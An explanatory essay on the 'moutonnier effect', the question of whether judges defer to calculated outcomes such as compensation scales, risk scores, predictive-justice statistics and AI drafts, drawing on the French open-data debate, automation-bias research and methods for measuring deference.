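# The moutonnier effect: do judges follow calculated outcomes rather than depart from them?

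## What is the moutonnier effect, and where does the idea come from?

The moutonnier effect is the supposed tendency of judges to adopt a calculated result once they have seen it, even where the law leaves them free to decide otherwise. The French adjective *moutonnier* comes from *mouton*, sheep, and describes people who do what everyone around them does. The worry developed in France between 2016 and 2018, when companies began to sell software that uses past judgments to estimate how a court will rule or how much it will award. It applies equally to older tools, such as compensation tables and sentencing guidelines, and to newer ones, such as AI systems that draft rulings.

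Suppose a judge has heard a claim for compensation and is inclined to award 12,000 euros. Before writing the judgment, she enters the main facts into a program and learns that courts in similar cases awarded 8,000 euros on average. She doesn't have to follow that figure. The claimant may have an injury that the program doesn't account for, or the judge may think other courts have awarded too little. She still awards 8,000. She may have realized that she had overvalued the claim, or 12,000 may have begun to look eccentric. Her written reasons will probably be the same in either case.

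The 8,000 euros on her screen is a *calculated outcome*, a result that a formula, table, statistical model or AI system produces and that a judge sees while remaining free to decide otherwise. Awarding any other amount is a *departure*, which researchers who study risk scores also call an *override*. *Deference* means adopting the calculated outcome when she would have decided differently without seeing it. If she was already inclined to award 8,000 euros, she matches the software without deferring to it. Her case still counts towards the *follow rate*, the share of cases in which the decision matches the calculated outcome for any reason.

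The judge may also respond to the software's figure in other ways. If she settles on 10,000, she has departed from the figure but has still been swayed by it. This is *anchoring*, the influence of a number seen beforehand on a later numerical judgment. If the program mixed minor injuries with grave ones and she adopts the average unchecked, she shows *automation bias*, an over-reliance on automated advice that leads people to miss its errors or not look for contrary evidence. The opposite error is *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to give automated advice less weight than its accuracy deserves. A judge who already believes that claimants exaggerate may trust the program when its figure is low and dismiss it when the figure is high. This is *selective adherence*, following automated advice mainly when it fits one's existing beliefs.

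### The French debate of 2016 to 2018

Much of the debate goes back to October 2016. Articles 20 and 21 of the law "for a digital Republic" of 7 October provided for the free public release of court decisions, after an analysis of the risk that people in them could be re-identified. A week later the Cour de cassation, France's highest court in civil and criminal matters, held a conference on case law and open data. On 24 October British and American researchers published an algorithm they had tested on nearly 600 cases of the European Court of Human Rights. According to Barraud, a legal scholar at Aix-Marseille, it reached the same result as the judges eight times out of ten. The court had already decided those cases, so the judges could not have been following the algorithm. Antoine Garapon also published the first version of his article "Les enjeux de la justice prédictive" that month.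 Ferrandi (2018), in *Les fonctions de la justice prédictive*, a master's thesis that follows the debate closely, identified it as the oldest French scholarly article to refer to the subject.

*Predictive justice* is the French label for software that estimates likely rulings or amounts from past decisions. Many lawyers disliked it, and Rouvière (2017) compared it to a crystal ball in *La justice prédictive, version moderne de la boule de cristal*. The Belgian volume *Le juge et l'algorithme* (2019) uses the label more broadly, to cover AI used inside the courts to help judges or even to replace them.

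The open-data law mattered because it could make far more decisions public. In 2016 the official website Légifrance published 10,313 decisions of the Cour de cassation and 3,047 selected decisions of the courts of appeal. The civil and criminal courts issued about 3.9 million decisions that year, roughly 290 times as many, and the law potentially opened all of them. Ferrandi notes that French judges could already search an internal database of civil appeal rulings, but software could now reduce such rulings to a single figure. Start-ups built products that promised to do this, and two courts of appeal tried such software in 2017. Ferrandi lists six conferences on the subject between October 2016 and June 2018, three of them at the Cour de cassation.

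In May 2017 the justice minister asked Loïc Cadiet, a law professor, to lead a study of how to apply the two articles, and he delivered its findings on 29 November. The Ministère de la Justice's *L'open data des décisions de justice* (2017), usually known as the Cadiet report, is mostly about privacy and databases, but a few paragraphs deal with prediction. Cadiet and his colleagues preferred the words "foreseeability" or "probability", since the programs estimate the chances of an outcome and do not reproduce legal reasoning. They warned that correlation does not necessarily mean causation, that past decisions may contain serial errors which an algorithm will repeat, and that a change in the law can make all the earlier decisions a poor guide.

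They also feared that judges' use of the tools could have "performative effects". A footnote explains that when people use a forecast to settle a decision, merely stating the forecast, whether or not it is sound, makes it pass for the right answer and so brings it about. This complicates testing the software. If a judge sees a forecast of 8,000 euros and awards that amount, but would otherwise have awarded 12,000, a vendor who compares the forecast with the judgment will record a correct prediction. The mission recommended a duty of transparency for algorithms, flexible public oversight and certification by an independent body.

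Bruno Pireyre, a member of the mission and a presiding judge at the Cour de cassation, had already described the worry more fully, and rejected it, at a conference of French-speaking judicial councils on 7 and 8 November 2017. *Le service public de la justice face à la justice prédictive* (2020), a text from Predictice, a French company that sells such software, includes the passage. Pireyre said some people would see the published decisions as a mental pressure on judges to make "conformist choices" and judge as most judges do, which would curb their creativity and slow the natural evolution of the law. He thought this underrated judges, who learn independence from their first days in the profession, and he asked how keeping a judge relatively ignorant of her colleagues' decisions could make her freer.

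That argument against withholding information is hard to rebut, but it does not settle whether seeing an average sways a judge more than the information warrants. Confidence in professional training is not evidence on that question. Predictice conceded a risk of self-fulfilling prophecy but argued that the effect had appeared mainly in fully automated systems, so the risk in court should be smaller. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and it gave no measurements of its own, though it acknowledged that they were needed.

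The first use of the phrase *effet moutonnier* for judges and software has not been established, but the idea was circulating by the end of 2017 under names such as "performative effect" and "conformism".

The problem was not entirely new. Licoppe and Dumoulin (2019), in *Judges, Algorithms, and Jurisprudence*, interviewed people about the French software trial and found that judges already used templates, reference tables and standard nomenclatures. In their account, the software reshaped an existing tension between judges' autonomy and the control exercised over their work. Legal scholars made a related complaint that the databases and programs "factualise" the law by replacing rules with a mass of past outcomes. Bordere (2026), in *Les algorithmes rêvent-ils d'un droit factualisé*, argues that this complaint is less about the law that courts apply than about how scholars think of law.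 This caution is useful because much of the French literature from these years consists of forecasts by people who had not watched a judge use the software.

Decisions were released in stages. The Cour de cassation (2025) says that it designed its own AI software in 2019 to anonymise them, and Parliament meanwhile banned the profiling of individual judges.

### Three claims in one phrase

In one sentence, Pireyre's summary of the fear goes from a judge's thinking to the majority's practice to the evolution of the law. The phrase "moutonnier effect" also conflates these three things, although evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

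**Deference** concerns one judge in one case, and it can occur without any wider effect. If the judge in the 12,000-euro example gives way to the software while her colleagues ignore it, the claimant loses 4,000 euros, but awards across the country vary as much as before. Even widespread deference need not make awards more alike. Ferrandi, citing Garapon, reports rather worrying disparities between different companies' predictions. Judges who each faithfully followed a different product would differ as much as the products do.

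**Convergence** means that many judges arrive at the same figure. This can happen without any deference, for instance because a higher court has laid down how to value a certain injury or because the judges have debated the question among themselves. The Ministère de la Justice report adds that once litigants can see that courts differ, they can raise the difference in argument, which may bring the courts' practice closer together. Cadiet's mission counted this as a benefit because it makes the law more predictable and treats like cases alike. Predictice also expected rulings to become more homogeneous, and advertised this. So when two courts that used to award 6,000 and 14,000 euros both come to award 10,000, one observer sees equality before the law and another sees judges following the herd, though the two may disagree only about why the judges changed their awards.

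**Freezing** means that the law stops developing because new rulings repeat old ones. Suppose software shows judges the average of 100 past awards, which is 8,000 euros. If one judge awards 12,000 instead, the average rises to about 8,040. If a hundred judges do, it rises to 10,000. But if all hundred follow the software, the average stays at 8,000, and the next judge sees an average of 200 awards, half of which were copied from the average of the other half.

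But convergence among judges does not have to stop the law from changing. Judges who all apply the same table will agree with one another, but their awards will still change whenever someone revises the table. The law can also stop changing while judges disagree, if each keeps repeating her own habits. It can even stop changing without any judge deferring, if cases never reach court. Predictice gives the example of a claimant who wants 100,000 euros and learns from the software that her chance of winning is 80 per cent, which gives both sides reason to settle at about 80,000. If enough disputes settle this way, courts get fewer occasions to reconsider a rule, and no study of how judges respond to software would detect this.

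### The kinds of calculated outcome

Researchers have looked for these effects in different settings, and the information given to judges varies widely. The Council of Europe's December 2018 charter on AI in the courts discusses civil uses, the risk of reoffending and "predictive" tools separately. The French colloquium volume *La barémisation de la justice* (2022) includes work on both tables and predictive algorithms as ways to help a judge decide. Five kinds of information matter for this question.

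| Kind | What the judge sees | What lies behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Scale (*barème*) | An amount or a range for the facts of the case | A formula or table that lawmakers, officials or judges chose |
| Guideline range | A lower and an upper limit for the sentence | A public body's view of what such an offence deserves |
| Risk score | A number or a label such as "high risk" | Records of how earlier defendants behaved |
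| Statistics on past rulings | An average, a spread or the odds of winning | What other judges decided |
| AI draft | A summary or a proposed ruling with reasons | A language model and the material it receives about the case |

A *scale* is a table or formula that turns the facts of a case into an amount or a range, and it may be binding or advisory. In 2010 the French justice ministry sent judges an advisory scale for child support, and many French criminal courts keep unofficial ones for traffic offences, partly so that judges who sit alone don't reach very different decisions. Guideline ranges do a similar job for sentences. Both scales and guideline ranges reflect someone's view of what the result should be, so a judge who follows them may be respecting that view rather than following the herd.

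Statistics on past rulings have no such authority. They describe what courts did, but a judge may start treating the usual award as the correct one without noticing. The averages also depend heavily on which cases are included. Ferrandi reports that insurers were lobbying for predictive software to include their out-of-court settlements, which would pull the averages down. The 8,000 euros on the screen might then partly reflect the lower sums insurers had paid in settlements.

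A *risk score* is a statistical estimate of the chance that a person will reoffend or miss a court date. It is by far the oldest of the statistical tools here. In 1928 Ernest Burgess, a Chicago sociologist, compared released prisoners from three prisons to sort candidates for parole by risk. The image of sheep fits risk scores badly, because a score summarises information about defendants and contains nothing about how other judges ruled. A score is also not a decision, so a judge can override "high risk" only if some rule or convention links that label to detention or a longer sentence.

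AI drafts are the newest kind. A *large language model* is an AI system that generates text, and some courts use one for research, summaries or draft rulings. A judge who is given only an average of 8,000 euros still has to write her own justification for awarding that amount. An AI draft already includes a justification, which she has to rewrite if she departs from the draft.

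## Why would a judge find it hard to depart from a calculated result?

The judge who was inclined to award 12,000 euros but awarded 8,000 may never have asked whether the program's average suited the case. She may have asked and concluded that the program was more likely to be right than she was. Or she may have still thought 12,000 was right but decided that defending it wasn't worth the trouble. Anchoring could also have shifted her own estimate before she weighed anything. These explanations can all apply to the same judge, but they lead to different predictions about when she will follow the program and what would stop her.

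### Failing to check

Psychologists first studied automation bias in aviation. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on her 1990s research with Kathleen Mosier and others, Skitka distinguishes two kinds of error. People make an error of *commission* when they follow wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. They make an error of *omission* when they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. A judge makes an error of commission if she awards 8,000 euros even though a medical report in the file describes a much more serious injury than those behind the average. She makes an error of omission if she leaves the medical report unopened because the program, which normally warns of unusual injuries, gave no warning.

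In Skitka's experiment, 80 students flew simulated flights, half of them with an automated aid. They kept a moving target centred with a joystick while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a marker. The aid announced these events and told them how to respond. Of 100 events, it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate, so they should have ignored the aid whenever it conflicted with the gauges or map.

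Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it missed 0.18 of the same six. The aided group therefore caught about 59 per cent and the unaided group 97 per cent. (Skitka's discussion gives 65 per cent for the aided group, which doesn't match her own average.) The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all six. They still gave more correct responses over the whole session, 88.67 out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right.

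The students thought that about 82 per cent of the aid's instructions were correct, when 94 per cent were, so exaggerated faith in the machine doesn't explain these errors. Skitka therefore tried to find out whether people had seen the contrary evidence and discounted it, or had never looked. She asked 70 other students to imagine flying an aircraft whose computer reported a fire in one engine while the gauges indicated a fire in the other. She told them how reliable each source was and asked which engine they would shut down. When they could see both sources, they generally followed the more reliable one, and when the two were equally reliable they showed no significant preference for the computer. Skitka concluded that people follow wrong advice mainly because they don't check it.

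That is fairly reassuring for a contested hearing, where the claimant's lawyer has every reason to draw the judge's attention to the medical report. It is less reassuring for a judge working alone through a pile of uncontested files, whose position is closer to that of the student with the joystick.

In another experiment with 144 students, Skitka found no significant reduction in either kind of error from adding a second crew member, telling students they must verify the aid's advice, or displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. Students taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions, 2.59 out of six compared with 3.84 after ordinary training, but were no better at noticing what the aid had missed. A panel of judges or a printed warning may therefore protect litigants less than one would hope, although students earning course credit have much less at stake than a court.

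Professional training may also offer only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 per cent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 per cent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3 and 45.5 per cent. Experience helped, but the effect was still large, which is a reason not to rely on a judge's professional habits alone. The product was simulated, so the figures don't measure how often radiologists make such mistakes at work. Generated text may have a similar effect. *The unintended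 negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using a large language model showed automation bias even when the model was wrong.

In a 2010 review, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey discuss three likely causes of automation bias: people prefer to save mental effort, they credit machines with superior analytical powers, and they work less hard when they feel they share a task. Citing this review and a 2012 systematic review by Kate Goddard and colleagues, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) say in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that psychologists now treat automation bias primarily as a problem of attention. Laux and Ruschemeier list tiredness, workload, task complexity, training and screen design among its supposed causes. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* adds that people are least likely to catch errors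 when a system has generally been reliable, when they have several tasks at once and when they are at the end of a shift.

If inattention is the cause, judges should defer most on busy days and when using tools that have worked well for them before. Strong contrary evidence in the file should make little difference until someone points it out, and then a large one.

### Good reasons to follow

A judge may also follow the program after examining the case carefully, because the program has the better record. Suppose the right award is 8,000 euros if an injury will heal and 12,000 euros if it will prove permanent. Half of such injuries heal. The judge predicts correctly in 70 per cent of cases and the program in 80 per cent. Their errors are independent, meaning that the judge is no more likely to be wrong when the program is wrong than when it is right.

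Out of 100 cases, the program and the judge will both be right in 56 and both wrong in 6. The program alone will be right in 24 (0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24) and the judge alone in 14 (0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14). They therefore disagree in 38 cases, and the program is right in 24 of those, or about 63 per cent. If the judge always follows the program, she will decide 80 cases correctly instead of 70. This deference is sensible on these numbers, but it will lead her to decide 14 cases wrongly that she would have got right by herself.

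Now suppose the judge thinks the injury is permanent and the program forecasts that it will heal. She has seen a recent scan that nobody entered into the program, and such scans are three times as common with permanent injuries as with those that heal. Before the scan, the odds were 24 to 14 in the program's favour. The scan triples her side of the odds, making them 24 to 42, so she is now right in about 64 per cent of such disagreements and ought to depart from the forecast. Any new evidence more than about 1.7 times as common with permanent injuries would justify departing. But if her 70 per cent record already reflects scans of this kind, she is counting the same evidence twice.

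The program's agreement should also reassure the judge less than she might think if their errors are not independent. If both rely on the same mistaken medical report, for example, they will tend to go wrong together. Suppose that their individual records stay the same but they are both wrong in 15 cases out of 100, instead of the 6 expected if their errors were independent. They will then agree in 80 cases and be right in 65 of those, or 81 per cent, compared with 90 per cent if their errors were independent.

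A judge who reasons in this way will follow accurate tools more than poor ones, and will depart from a tool's result when she has relevant information that the tool lacks. The students in the engine story behaved roughly like this once they knew how reliable each source was, but judges seldom have reliability figures.

It is also harder to say what "right 80 per cent of the time" means in law than in medicine, where an injury either heals or doesn't. *Man and Machine*, a review of research on AI and judges (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), concentrates on risk scores partly because a missed court date or a new offence gives a fairly clear test of a prediction, whereas it is difficult to measure whether an award of damages was appropriate. Laux and Ruschemeier go further and argue that no standard outside the legal procedure can establish that a judicial decision is correct. The algorithm that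 matched the European Court of Human Rights eight times out of ten was "right" only in that it agreed with the judges. A judge on that court who disagreed with it would have learned that her view was unusual, which is weaker evidence of a mistake than a measurable outcome would be. Where earlier judges copied one another, the number of past awards behind an average is even weaker evidence that the average is right.

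### The cost of departing

A judge may follow the program even when she is fairly sure it is wrong, if being wrong alone would be worse for her than being wrong along with other judges. Suppose the program calculates an award of 8,000 euros. If she awards 12,000 and a higher court finds that excessive, the parties can point to the figure she rejected. If she awards 8,000 and that proves too low, she can say that she followed the usual practice.

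Let *p* be her confidence that departing is right, *B* the cost to her of a wrong departure, *b* the cost to her of wrongly following, and *c* the extra effort of giving reasons for a departure. Departing costs her *c* for certain, plus *B* with probability 1 − *p*. Following costs her *b* with probability *p*. She departs only if *c* + (1 − *p*)*B* is less than *pb*, which gives

*p* > (*B* + *c*) / (*B* + *b*).

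The units are arbitrary, since only the proportions matter. The values below are illustrations and not measurements of real judges.

| Situation | *B* | *b* | *c* | Confidence she needs to depart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal blame, no extra effort | 1 | 1 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal blame, reasons required | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 70% |
| Heavier blame for departing, no extra effort | 3 | 1 | 0 | 75% |
| Heavier blame for departing, reasons required | 3 | 1 | 0.4 | 85% |
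| Heavier blame for following, reasons required | 1 | 3 | 0.4 | 35% |

The judge with the scan was 64 per cent sure of her view. That would be enough if blame were equal and departing took no extra effort, but it is well short of the 85 per cent she needs here. To reach 85 per cent, she would need evidence nearly ten times as common with permanent injuries as with those that heal. So she awards 8,000, although she thinks 12,000 is more likely to be right. Telling her to pay closer attention would not change the award, because she has not overlooked anything.

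The effort of giving reasons can be enough to keep a judge from departing from the calculated result. If *c* is greater than *b*, the threshold rises above 100 per cent, and a judge who weighed only *c* and *b* would follow a result that she knew to be wrong. An AI draft could create this situation more easily than a bare average, since its ready-made reasons support only one outcome. But *c* counts only the difference in effort, so it falls to zero if she has to justify following the program just as fully.

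The consequences for a judge can also depend on the direction of the departure. If she releases a defendant with a high risk score before trial and he commits a robbery, everyone can see her mistake. But if she detains a defendant with a low score who would have stayed out of trouble, nobody will ever know. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi discuss this gap as a difficulty for researchers, who can observe new offences only among people whom judges released. It also shields judges from blame for needless detention. The model therefore predicts that judges will override low scores more readily than high ones, a difference that inattention gives no reason to expect.

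Appeals could make it harder or easier for a judge to depart from the calculated result. A higher court raises *B* and *c* if it examines departures closely but lets unexplained conformity pass. If it also overturns judgments because the judge adopted a figure without considering the case, it raises *b*, which makes departing easier.

The evidence on accountability comes largely from outside the courts. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports simulated flights by students and commercial pilots. In both groups, people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. Accountability of this kind gives people a reason not to follow automation blindly, but it may be hard to impose. When Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in an experiment, performance didn't change significantly. In a later analysis, the pilots' own sense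 of accountability stood out. Careful pilots may be more inclined to feel accountable and to check, so the finding is weak support for adding a formal duty.

It also matters who a person must answer to. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla consider managers who report figures to someone else. These managers may expect that person to value an algorithm's objectivity, which would make its advice safer to follow. But the paper also notes that people who expect to account for a decision examine information more critically, and so may give more weight to an algorithm's imperfections. A judge could face the same conflict if the public trusts the score but the appeal court does not.

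A heavy workload leaves a judge less time to find the problem in the medical report and, if she finds it, less time to write the extra pages of reasons. More time for each case would help with both. A reminder to check would help only a judge who had missed the problem, and it might not help her much if *Automation*'s experiments are a guide.

### What pulls the other way

A judge may also depart too readily. Algorithm aversion can make her ignore a tool that would improve her decisions, especially after she has seen it fail. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite several studies in which people penalised algorithms more heavily than humans for errors. Suppose that the judge in the injury example sees the program make one absurd mistake and decides that it is right only 60 per cent of the time. She will then believe that she is right in about 61 per cent of their disagreements. If the program is still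 right 80 per cent of the time, she is right in only 37 per cent of them. She will depart often and confidently, and get 70 cases right when she could have got 80.

Efforts to prevent automation bias can have the same result. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people may overcorrect and discount AI output too heavily, which would waste the systems' advantages and could violate the rights of the people concerned. They suggest that European lawmakers may have preferred this kind of mistake because it at least leaves humans in charge. However, a litigant could still lose because the judge distrusted a correct calculation.

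Professional independence works differently, because it needn't involve any distrust of the tool. The threshold model so far leaves out a judge's concern for the parties. Suppose that a wrong result weighs on her conscience whether she departed or followed, and that this adds 6 to both *B* and *b*. The threshold that was 85 per cent then falls to 9.4/16, or about 59 per cent. The judge with the scan, at 64 per cent, would now depart, because she still cares about blame but it is a small part of what she cares about.

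Eltis (2024), in *Déléguer l'autorité au système ?*, fears that AI will wear this independence down. She describes judges losing confidence in their own abilities, which she calls *dé-agencement*, and becoming timid as a result. In the model, *p* would shrink over the years even if the costs stayed the same, so a judge would become less willing to depart the longer she used the tool. Her argument draws on research about Chinese courts but includes no measurements of her own. By contrast, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Stevenson and Doleac found the influence of a sentencing risk tool falling over time.

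The most defensible reason to depart is that the judge knows something relevant that the tool doesn't have. In Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's framework, a risk tool works from recorded facts, such as age and criminal history. A judge has those facts too, and can add others that the data don't contain, such as expressions of remorse or a gang tattoo. But she can also be swayed by what they call noise, which includes her own fatigue and cues that stand out but predict little, such as a defendant's demeanour. Useful knowledge and noise can feel much the same to her. Suppose the claimant's nervous manner sways the judge in the injury example as strongly as the scan does. If that manner has nothing to do with healing, she will depart even though the program is still right 63 per cent of the time.

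A judge can depart from a calculated result without disputing the prediction. For example, she may accept that an offender is unlikely to reoffend but still impose a prison sentence because the crime was serious.

These forces appear to be strong with risk scores, but Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report frequent overrides in the field and conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance. Their evidence comes overwhelmingly from the United States and covers only a few tools, all of which predict conduct. It is weaker evidence about a compensation average or an AI draft, where the judge may have no later event to test the result against.

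## How can deference be told apart from agreement?

In an invented example, a bail tool recommends release or detention in 100 cases, and the judges who see its recommendations match them in 70. In 100 similar cases, the judges don't see the recommendation, which a clerk works out afterwards, and they match it in 64. The follow rate with the tool is 70 per cent, but most of that agreement would have existed without it. Showing judges the recommendation raised the number of matches by 6 out of a possible 36, or one in six.

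Even that may overstate the tool's influence, because with only 100 cases in each group, chance alone could easily produce a gap of 6. But the gap is a net figure, and effects in opposite directions may have partly cancelled out. The totals would be the same if the tool led 20 judges to adopt its result and 14 others to depart from a result they would otherwise have reached.

Judges and tools also agree more often when both are accurate. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) shows how to calculate this for two advisers who decide independently. In the injury example, the judge and the program would agree in 62 cases out of 100 before she saw its forecast. If the program's accuracy rose from 80 to 90 per cent, they would agree in 66. A court that buys a more accurate tool can therefore expect its follow rate to rise even if its judges never see the forecasts.

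Real figures can resemble the invented ones. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report that in a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, bail decisions matched a tool's recommendation in 69.9 per cent of cases without the tool and 75.5 per cent with it.

### Asking for the decision twice

The most direct way to detect deference is to have a judge record a decision, show her the calculated outcome and let her decide again. The *switch rate* is the share of cases in which she changes to the calculated outcome. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies of people deciding with AI advice and found that 20 used such a procedure.

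The rate at which a judge switches to the tool's answer is more useful when calculated only from the cases in which she first disagreed with it, since only in those could she switch. In a pilot for *Algorithm, Expert, or Both?* (2024), ten students never changed a yes-or-no decision that the advice confirmed, so the researchers stopped showing them confirming advice. If a judge disagrees with the tool in 36 cases out of 100 and switches in 6, her switch rate is 6 per cent of all cases but 17 per cent of those in which she disagreed.

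A switch rate counts sensible and foolish changes equally. Raees and Papangelis describe two measures, proposed by Schemmer and colleagues in 2023, that separate them. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switched when they were wrong at first and the advice was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they kept their answer when they were right at first and the advice was wrong.

In the injury example, the program was right in 24 of the disagreements and the judge in 14. If she switches in 12 of the 24 and 7 of the 14, she chooses no better than a coin toss would, and she ends up with 75 correct decisions out of 100. If she switches in 18 of the 24 and only 1 of the 14, she ends up with 87. Her switch rate is 50 per cent both times. But these measures can only be used when the correct answer is known, and it isn't known for a sentence or an award of damages.

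For amounts and sentence lengths, researchers can measure how far a person moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a judge first has 12 months in mind, sees a recommendation of 24 and imposes 18. The weight of advice is (18 − 12) / (24 − 12), or 0.5. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the recommendation, and 1 would mean she adopted it. In a follow rate, her 18 months would count as a departure, even though the recommendation raised her sentence by six months.

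Averages of this measure are typically near 0.3. Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024) explain that two different habits can produce that value (*In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*). One person might move 30 per cent of the way towards the advice every time, while another might ignore it in 70 per cent of cases and adopt it completely in the rest. The second habit is much closer to what critics of the moutonnier effect have in mind. Distinguishing the two requires looking at the full spread of values.

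Results also depend on how studies handle awkward cases. The formula is undefined when the first answer equals the advice, and *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* treats those cases as missing. It also resets values below 0 or above 1 to the nearer limit, a common practice. A judge who reacts against the recommended 24 months by lowering her answer from 12 months to 6 then scores 0 instead of −0.5, as if she had ignored the recommendation. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* uses absolute distances, which would give her +0.5, the same score as the judge who moved halfway towards the recommendation.

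Small gaps can also distort the average. A judge who adopts advice one month away from her own view and ignores advice 24 months away averages 0.5, although she has moved only one month out of a possible 25. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) therefore leaves out the smallest gaps when averaging and adds a pooled estimate that gives large gaps more weight.

A bigger problem with applying two-step experiments to courts is that judges don't normally write down a first answer. Writing one down may reduce deference, since people tend to stay close to their own initial estimate, as *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* notes. A judge who finds the score at the front of the file has no such estimate, so the experiments may understate deference in court. They may also overstate it, if some people would have changed their minds on a second reading anyway. A comparison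 group that decides twice without advice would show how often this happens.

Neither measure shows how closely a judge examines an AI's reasoning when she already agrees with its conclusion. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites research showing that people who agree with an AI's conclusion may examine its reasoning less closely. A judge who likes the result of an AI draft could sign reasons she would have rejected if she had been writing the decision herself, and her switch rate would still be zero.

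### Planted errors and score thresholds

When researchers don't have a person's answer from before they saw the advice, they can plant errors in the advice, as Skitka did in her simulated flights, and measure how often people adopt them. This rate is more informative when compared with a baseline, because people make some of the same mistakes unaided. If 40 out of 100 judges repeat a draft's reference to a repealed statute, and 5 out of 100 cite that statute without the draft, the draft accounts for about 35 of the 40 errors.

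Accepting a planted error is good evidence that a person failed to check, but planting errors in a real litigant's case would be unethical, so the evidence comes from simulations. The errors must also be beyond dispute, such as a citation to a repealed statute rather than an award that merely looks low. If all the advice is wrong, a judge who rejects everything will get a perfect score, so the test should include sound advice too. Of the 22 studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 13 measured over-reliance but only 8 measured under-reliance.

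Ordinary court records can also provide evidence of deference when a tool changes its recommendation at a fixed score. Suppose a tool labels defendants "high risk" from 60 points upwards. Defendants with 59 and 60 points are nearly alike, so if judges detain 40 per cent of the first group and 48 per cent of the second, the label probably caused most of the jump. *Algorithm as Experiment* (2021) describes this method, called regression discontinuity, for scores used to recommend jail or release.

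The jump measures only the label's effect on defendants near the threshold. A judge who reads the number itself and grows steadily stricter as it rises may show no jump, even though the score influences her in every case. The method also works poorly with coarse scores. If a tool has only three possible scores, defendants on either side of the threshold may have very different records, and judges would treat them differently even without a label. Researchers also cannot attribute the jump to the label if something else changes at 60 points, such as a rule that sends high-risk defendants to another judge.

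### Random assignment and the missing outcomes

A court can avoid most of these difficulties by showing the tool's result in randomly chosen cases and withholding it in the others. The two groups will be alike on average, so a difference in decisions larger than chance would produce is the effect of showing the result. Comparing decisions before and after a court adopts a tool is weaker evidence, because the law, the judges and the defendants may all have changed in the meantime. But random assignment gives only an average effect, so researchers can't use it to identify the cases in which a judge deferred, or to distinguish a judge who stopped thinking from one who sensibly updated her view.

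It is even harder to find out whether the tool made decisions more accurate, because nobody sees what detained defendants would have done. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. Suppose a judge releases 70 of 100 defendants and 12 of those 70 reoffend. If she had released all 100, anywhere from 12 to 42 could have reoffended.

Detained defendants may differ from released ones with the same age and record in ways that no database records. For example, a judge may have detained a man because he threatened a witness in the corridor. Assuming that he would have behaved like similar defendants who were released ignores this information, and *Algorithmic Decision Making in the Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2018) warns that such estimates may be badly biased.

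Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a 2018 study in which Kleinberg and colleagues partly made up for the lack of data on what detained defendants would have done if released. Cases went at random to judges who differed in leniency, so the behaviour of the extra defendants whom lenient judges released gave some indication of how strict judges' detainees would have behaved. For defendants whom even the most lenient judges detained, the researchers could only test a range of assumptions. They also chose bail decisions in which judges were legally required to consider only the risk of flight or rearrest, so that the study wouldn't count a judge's wish to punish as a bad prediction.

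Ben-Michael and colleagues show that random assignment removes part of the problem. Let *S* be the number of defendants in 100 who would stay out of trouble if released. Nobody knows *S*, but it should be the same in both groups. The number of needless detentions is *S* minus the number of defendants who were released and stayed out of trouble, which researchers can observe. When researchers subtract one group's needless detentions from the other's, *S* cancels out.

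| Invented figures, per 100 defendants | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Released and behaved well | 58 | 56 |
| Released and reoffended | 12 | 10 |
| Detained | 30 | 34 |
| Needlessly detained | *S* − 58 | *S* − 56 |

The tool led to two fewer releases that ended in a new offence and two more needless detentions, so four more people went to jail. If both kinds of error count equally, the tool made no difference to accuracy. Someone who thinks a needless detention is less serious than a new offence would call the same result an improvement. Researchers can know the change in errors without knowing how many errors the judges made in either group.

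The calculation also assumes that showing the score affects a defendant's behaviour only through the judge's decision, and that seeing a score in one case does not affect how the judge decides another.

### When the experiment changes the judge

Raji and Liu (2025), in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind*, doubt the second assumption. In their model, each judge has a decision she would make on her own. If the tool recommends something else, she follows it with probability *J*, her *responsiveness*, which is in effect her switch rate among disagreements. Earlier studies mostly treated *J* as a fixed trait. Raji and Liu let it depend on the cases she has already seen, in three alternative models:

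- **Treatment exposure:** *J* = *b* + *a* × (the share of her earlier cases that came with a score). People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores only now and then may disregard them in order to treat all her cases alike.
- **Capacity constraint:** *J* = *b* − *a* × (the share that came with a high-risk score). A judge can act on only so many warnings.
- **Low trust:** *J* = *b* − *a* × (the share that came with a score that proved wrong). Clinicians who receive too many false alarms start to ignore them in much the same way.

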